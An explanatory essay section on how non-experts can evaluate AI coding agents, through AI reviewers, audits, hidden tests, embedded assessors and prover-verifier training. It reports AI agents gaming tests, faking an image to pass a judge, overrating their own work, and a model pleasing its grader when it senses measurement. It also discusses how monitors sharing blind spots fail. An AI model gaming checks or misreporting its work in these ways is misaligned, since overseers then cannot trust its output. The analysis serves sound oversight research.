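AI reviewers look better when their job is to find problems for a person to check. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

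This division of labor is promising, but the contractors could read code. Wen and colleagues also point out that researchers had rarely tested such assistance on subtle, misleading errors, which people need the most help with.

More recent results also suggest that AI criticism is useful but incomplete. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the AI agents flagged many broken tasks, but fewer than the engineers did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving AI agents real freelance projects, including web apps and data analysis. The agents tended to overrate their own work, so a separate AI critic inspected it as a demanding client would. The agents then revised the work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The center says this improved the results but gives no figures.

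A specific criticism is more useful to the shop's owner than a score because she can sometimes check it. If a reviewer says that returning a $50 sale item refunds only $45, she can place an order, return it and look at the amount. A score of eight out of ten for the refund form gives her nothing to test, and neither does a report that there are no bugs, however detailed it is.

The owner can't check other criticisms herself. If a reviewer said the price calculation was in five places, she would have to take the reviewer's word for it or ask someone to look. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of cases in which their AI judges had rejected working code. In a third of them, the judge had complained about statements that weren't in the function, or about missing features that were there. A developer would quickly dismiss such a complaint, but the owner might respond by having an agent rewrite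 code that worked.

### Who reviews the reviewer

An owner who can't judge code can't easily judge a code reviewer either. She could ask another model to evaluate an AI reviewer, but then she would have to decide whether to trust that model. Each reviewer also gives her another simple metric. A dashboard could show that the AI reviewer approved 94% of this month's changes, but she would understand that figure no better than she understands a complexity score.

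She can't check the engineering manager's opinion of Tom's code either. But the manager is unlikely to make the same mistakes as Tom, whereas two AI models may have learned from much of the same data. Garg raises the concern that a monitor built on the same base model as the system it monitors may share that system's blind spots. This could happen even if the monitor shows no favoritism.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 80 good and 20 bad, and a typical reviewer approves 90% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones. If there are two reviewers, both must approve a change before the shop releases it.

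| Review | Good changes released | Bad changes released | Share of released changes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| One reviewer | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | about 65 | about 2 | 3% |
| Two reviewers with identical errors | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| One reviewer with most of the agent's blind spots, who approves 80% of the bad changes | 72 | 16 | 18% |

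The second reviewer helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's, and not at all if they are identical. The independent pair would disagree about 23 of the 100 changes, and the identical pair would never disagree. The owner could easily take agreement as a sign of quality and choose the identical pair, which would let through three times as many bad changes.

The table also depends on somebody knowing the reviewer's error rates. One way to measure them is to plant bugs and count how many the reviewer finds. Crupi and colleagues did this with 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted. Each model then caught at least 88% of the planted bugs. But GPT-4-turbo had accepted half of the incorrect Java functions that it and other models had written. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the planted bugs were in functions both models had already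 judged correctly, and some of the other functions had failed because of unclear instructions. Still, an owner who tested her reviewer only with planted bugs could greatly overestimate the reviewer's accuracy.

She could instead compare the reviewer's verdicts with test results, but then she would need to know whether the tests are reliable. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Crupi and colleagues had to discard nine Java problems because an empty function passed their tests.

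Even a careful measurement can go out of date. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of human evaluators, about 3%. It then used the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Projects people accepted | Projects the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

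The AI judge overestimated the newer models by a factor of two to three. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. Its actual 3D model was crude, but a reviewer could only discover this by opening the 3D file, and AI agents are still weak at using such software. The judge therefore had much the same weaknesses as the agents it was judging.

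The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. Such a judge could therefore help an owner who only wants to choose between two agents, but it would badly mislead her about whether the higher-ranked agent is good enough to work unsupervised.

The risk increases if the reviewer's approval becomes the goal. An agent that revises its work until a critic approves may fix real problems, but it may also stumble on a mistake the critic can't see. In ImpossibleBench, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised both their honest pass rate and their gaming rate. Training an agent on the reviewer's scores goes further, because it rewards the agent for any mistake the reviewer misses. The reviewer's errors could then stop being independent of the agent's, even if they were at first. Wen and colleagues saw something like this with human reviewers. The model learned to satisfy their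 habits without ever seeing their tests.

The owner can still use AI reviewers. If someone competent has recently measured a reviewer's errors on the same kind of work, and those errors differ from the agent's, she can rely on it much as she relies on a smoke detector without understanding how it works. She can also use a less reliable reviewer where its mistakes do little harm. For example, it could decide which of forty pull requests the engineering manager reads first. As long as the manager eventually reads them all, a bad ranking would only cause a delay.

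## Ways to evaluate agents when the overseer cannot read the code

An owner who can't read code will probably always need some help from people who can, but those people don't have to read everything. She can have them check a small part of an agent's work, then draw conclusions about the rest from what they find. She can also arrange the work so that she can see more of its faults herself.

### Auditing a random sample

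Suppose the owner is choosing between two coding agents. Agent A passes the tests on 80% of its changes and Agent B on 70%. She hires experienced developers to review a random sample of the changes that passed, without telling them which agent wrote each one. Assuming that changes that fail the tests are useless, she gets these results:

| | Passed the tests | Experts accepted, of those that passed | Usable work |
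|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Agent B | 70% | 65% | 45.5% |

The audit reverses the ranking, but its sample may be too small to show that B is better. B leads by 5.5 points in usable work, but if the experts reviewed 100 changes per agent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 16. There is fairly good evidence that the tests overstate A's performance more than B's, because the difference in acceptance rates is 15 points, plus or minus about 13.5.

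She would need about 700 reviews per agent to have an 80% chance of confirming a real lead of 5.5 points. At half an hour each, those 1,400 reviews would take 700 hours of expert time. She would need fewer if both agents attempted the same tasks, since a hard task would then count against both. If the agents cost the same, she could also choose B, because the evidence leans toward B and a mistake would probably do little harm.

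Statisticians have a general method for correcting a cheap measure with a small expert sample, called prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

estimate = λ × (average cheap score of the unreviewed work) + average of (expert score − λ × cheap score) in the reviewed work.

λ sets how much weight the automated score gets. Suppose Agent A has made 10,000 changes that nobody reviewed, and 80% passed the tests. The experts review another 100, chosen at random regardless of test results. Of these, 82 passed the tests and the experts accept 42. With λ = 1, the estimate is 80% + (42% − 82%), or 40%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the tests are badly biased.

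The tests don't save the owner much reviewing, though. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* measures the saving by the "effective sample size", the number of expert reviews that would give the same precision on their own. With the best λ for Agent A, 0.5, 100 reviews combined with the tests are as precise as about 120 reviews alone. If experts accepted 95% of the changes that passed, that number would be about 480. Correcting for a bad test's errors therefore takes much more expert time than correcting for a good one's. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes that gains in practice are often small, and that inaccurate predictions can make the results worse.

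*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) says that most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence what the experts review next, and it develops a version without this assumption. An owner who sends her experts extra work from A after A has a bad week breaks the assumption, so she should not use the simple formula.

Auditing a sample corrects the estimate of average quality but leaves most of the bad changes in the code. If 2% of an agent's changes contain a serious security flaw, a sample of 100 changes has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, but the reviewer may miss the flaw. Experts disagree about quality, so the owner should include some human-written changes as a baseline, as METR did, and have two people review at least part of the sample. She also needs a new audit when the model changes.

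The statistical correction is well established, and METR's study shows that expert review can change evaluation results a lot. There is much less evidence that such audits lead companies to choose better agents.

### Tests the agent never sees

Someone who hasn't seen the agent's code should write the tests from the feature description. If an agent misunderstands the rule for sale items and refunds $45 instead of $50, tests based on its code will also have $45 as the correct refund. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice for writing the tests because it may misread the description in the same way.

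The owner can help write these tests because she knows how her shop should behave. She could describe 20 cases in plain English, such as a customer who returns a $50 sale item and should get $50 back. She could then pay a developer for a day or two to turn the cases into tests. The tests would catch many kinds of wrong behavior, but they would catch a security flaw only if someone thought to test for it.

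In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming but made agents worse at normal tasks. A sensible compromise is to give the agent one set of tests to work with and grade it on another. If the agent passes 90% of the visible set and 60% of the hidden one, it may have gamed the visible tests, or the hidden tests may check for behavior nobody asked for. A developer has to look at some of the failures to find out which.

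Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use, because each failure report gives the agent some information about them. Even without learning, an agent can get a bad change through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of five passes is 41%. The owner should therefore limit the number of attempts and replace tests that an agent or its maker has seen. Some models' training data included answers to SWE-bench tasks.

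New tests may be easier or harder than the ones they replace, which makes scores hard to compare over time. Running both sets on the same agent once would show the difference.

### Following the code after release

Some faults that an expert might miss on the first day show up later. A company can track how many changes it has to revert (undo), how many defects customers report, and how long the next change takes. Its owner can understand all three, and they are closer to what she cares about than a pass rate.

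The obvious problem is delay, because after a year of waiting for good data, the owner may know a lot about a model she no longer uses. A shorter period, such as 90 days, gives faster results but misses problems like Tom's, which took six months to appear. She also has to track every change for the same amount of time. Otherwise a new agent will look better than an old one just because its code has had less time to fail.

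Attributing defects to the right agent is harder. When the refund form went wrong, the last person to change the pricing code had inherited it from Tom, so blaming the most recent author would have missed him. Agents may also get different kinds of work. If the engineering manager gives the hard tasks to the agent she trusts most, that agent may end up with the most defects. A large company can solve this second problem by assigning tasks to agents at random.

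A company can compare two agents by how often it has to revert their changes, but this takes a large sample. If it reverts 4% of one agent's changes and 6% of the other's, it needs about 1,900 changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small company might not make that many in several years. Teams can also manipulate these numbers, for instance by leaving a bad change in place and calling the repair an improvement.

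A cheaper approach is to try a likely future change right away. The owner could give a copy of the code to a different agent, ask it to exclude sale items from discount codes, and run her hidden tests on the result. The agent would need to change one rule in Clara's version, but find and change five places in Tom's. This would probably cost a few dollars.

The studies by Patel, Pan and their colleagues used follow-up tasks in a similar way. The method still depends on guessing which changes the shop will need. Also, nobody has shown that an agent's difficulty with code predicts how difficult a human developer will find it.

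### Keeping some measures out of rewards

Austin's theory suggests keeping some measures informational, so that nobody has a reason to game them. A small buyer can do this easily. If the owner has 30 changes audited and tells nobody outside the shop, the AI company can't train its model to do well on that audit.

AI companies advertise their scores on famous benchmarks, so they have a reason to train their models to do well on them. An AI laboratory can keep a private measure out of training, but if the measure shows a problem, the staff will change the training until the score improves. The laboratory has then selected for a better score, even though the model was never directly rewarded for it.

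Choosing the version with the highest score can make that score misleading, even without gaming. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 versions of a model that are all equally good, and experts would accept 45% of each version's work. The laboratory audits 100 changes per version and picks the version with the highest score. By luck alone, that score will average about 54%. Auditing a new sample of the chosen version's work would correct the error, as long as the laboratory does not use that sample to choose again.

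The agent may also behave differently if it can tell that someone is measuring it. A model that tries to please its grader, as o3 increasingly did during training, can treat a measure as a test even when the overseer uses it only for information. Auditing a sample of ordinary work after it is finished, without revealing in advance which changes will be sampled, should help. This recommendation comes mostly from theory, since none of the experiments compared agents under secret and announced audits.

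### Hiring people who can judge

The shop's owner could pay an experienced developer for one day a month to read a sample of changes and explain the worst problems. She already knows what is wrong with Tom's discount feature, so she can test candidates by showing it to them and seeing who finds the five copies. Ideally, the reviewer shouldn't also earn money from repairing the code.

In late 2026, two AI companies brought in outside judgment on a much larger scale by letting assessors work inside them. These assessors mainly examine the risks of AI models, not the quality of ordinary code, but governments and the public, like the shop's owner, have to rely on claims they can't check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, and that evaluators need both expertise and independence.

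According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

METR's first major assessment under closer access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment included about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work on a single question. METR took no payment for it.

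In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the missing evidence themselves.

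In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give less access than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

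The published terms show how access and publication can each limit an assessment:

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.
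- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its rule on conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

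Assessors may also hold back without any formal restriction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise with four AI companies, in which METR let companies withdraw silently. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this, but a hired reviewer at any company has the same problem if they want to be invited back.

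These arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether they make AI companies safer. There is some evidence that expert review can lead to corrections. After examining part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions. Similarly, the shop's owner would waste her money if she paid for a monthly review and then released everything regardless of what it found.

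### Making the work easier to check

Asking for smaller changes is easy, and a reviewer is more likely to read 100 lines carefully than 2,000. But an agent could add each copy of a duplicated price calculation in a separate small change, and each change might look fine, so someone still has to look at the whole program from time to time.

A written specification gives everyone something to check the work against. The password study offers some evidence that this helps, since freelancers given a security instruction were less likely to store passwords insecurely. It also shows the limits, since the owner has to know what to ask for and be able to tell whether she got it. An experienced developer could write a standard list of requirements once, such as secure password storage and limits on guessing discount codes, for the owner to attach to every task.

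AI laboratories can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a prover-verifier game on grade-school math problems. The prover writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Training sometimes rewards the prover for convincing the verifier with a correct solution and sometimes for convincing it with a wrong one. As the verifier gets better at spotting tricks, a prover rewarded for correct solutions has to write them clearly enough for the verifier to distinguish them from deceptive ones.

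*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the training also made solutions easier to check for people with limited time. Wen and colleagues found the opposite when they rewarded a model for passing easy tests. But the model with the easier-to-check solutions solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by training two models. The solver learns to solve the problem, and the translator learns to rewrite the solution, without changing the answer, in a form the verifier can check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and its translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained with a method similar to the 2024 one got only 22.3% right, though this may be partly because it couldn't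 reason before writing its solution.

Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. These math problems also have a single correct answer, while the shop's discount feature could be correct today and still be hard to change next year. The theory behind these games assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly, but Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers recognized only about half of the incorrect one-line assertions they saw, so a format that should be easy to check may not be.

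### Which methods suit which overseer

| Method | Small firm without developers | Large software company | AI laboratory | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | About 30 changes at a time, to find common problems | Hundreds per agent, to compare agents | A new sample for each model it considers releasing | Evidence that experts reject much work that passes; established statistics |
| Hidden tests | Plain-English cases that a hired developer turns into tests | A separate team of test writers | New private tasks that stay out of training | Evidence that hiding tests reduces gaming; inference on how often to replace them |
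| Delayed outcomes | A record of failures and repair bills | Reverts and defects, with tasks assigned at random | Follow-up tasks on the model's own code | Experiments with follow-up tasks; otherwise inference |
| Informational measures | Private audits | Results that stay out of performance reviews | Measures that affect neither training nor the choice of model | Mostly inference from theory |
| Hired expertise | A developer for a day a month | Its own senior developers, plus outside specialists | Outside assessors with broad access | Some evidence of corrections; little on overall results |
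| Easier checking | Small changes and a standard list of requirements | The same, plus regular reviews of the whole program | Training for checkable output | Small experiments, mostly outside software |

The small firm should probably first pay a developer to write the hidden tests and read a few dozen changes. It can't afford enough reviews to rank two similar agents, but it can find out whether something is badly wrong. If a problem affects one change in ten, a random sample of 30 changes has a 96% chance of including at least one with the problem.

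A large software company has people who can judge code, so its main problem is their limited time. It should use their reviews to check whether its simple metrics still work, and send them a random sample of changes as well as those that look suspicious. It is also the only one of the three that can easily learn from delayed outcomes, since it makes enough changes and can assign them at random.

An AI laboratory has plenty of experts and can repeat an experiment thousands of times, but it also optimizes most heavily against its own measures. It should put more effort into keeping some tasks and reviewers separate from the people who train the model. Outsiders cannot confirm that it has done so unless it allows an inspection.
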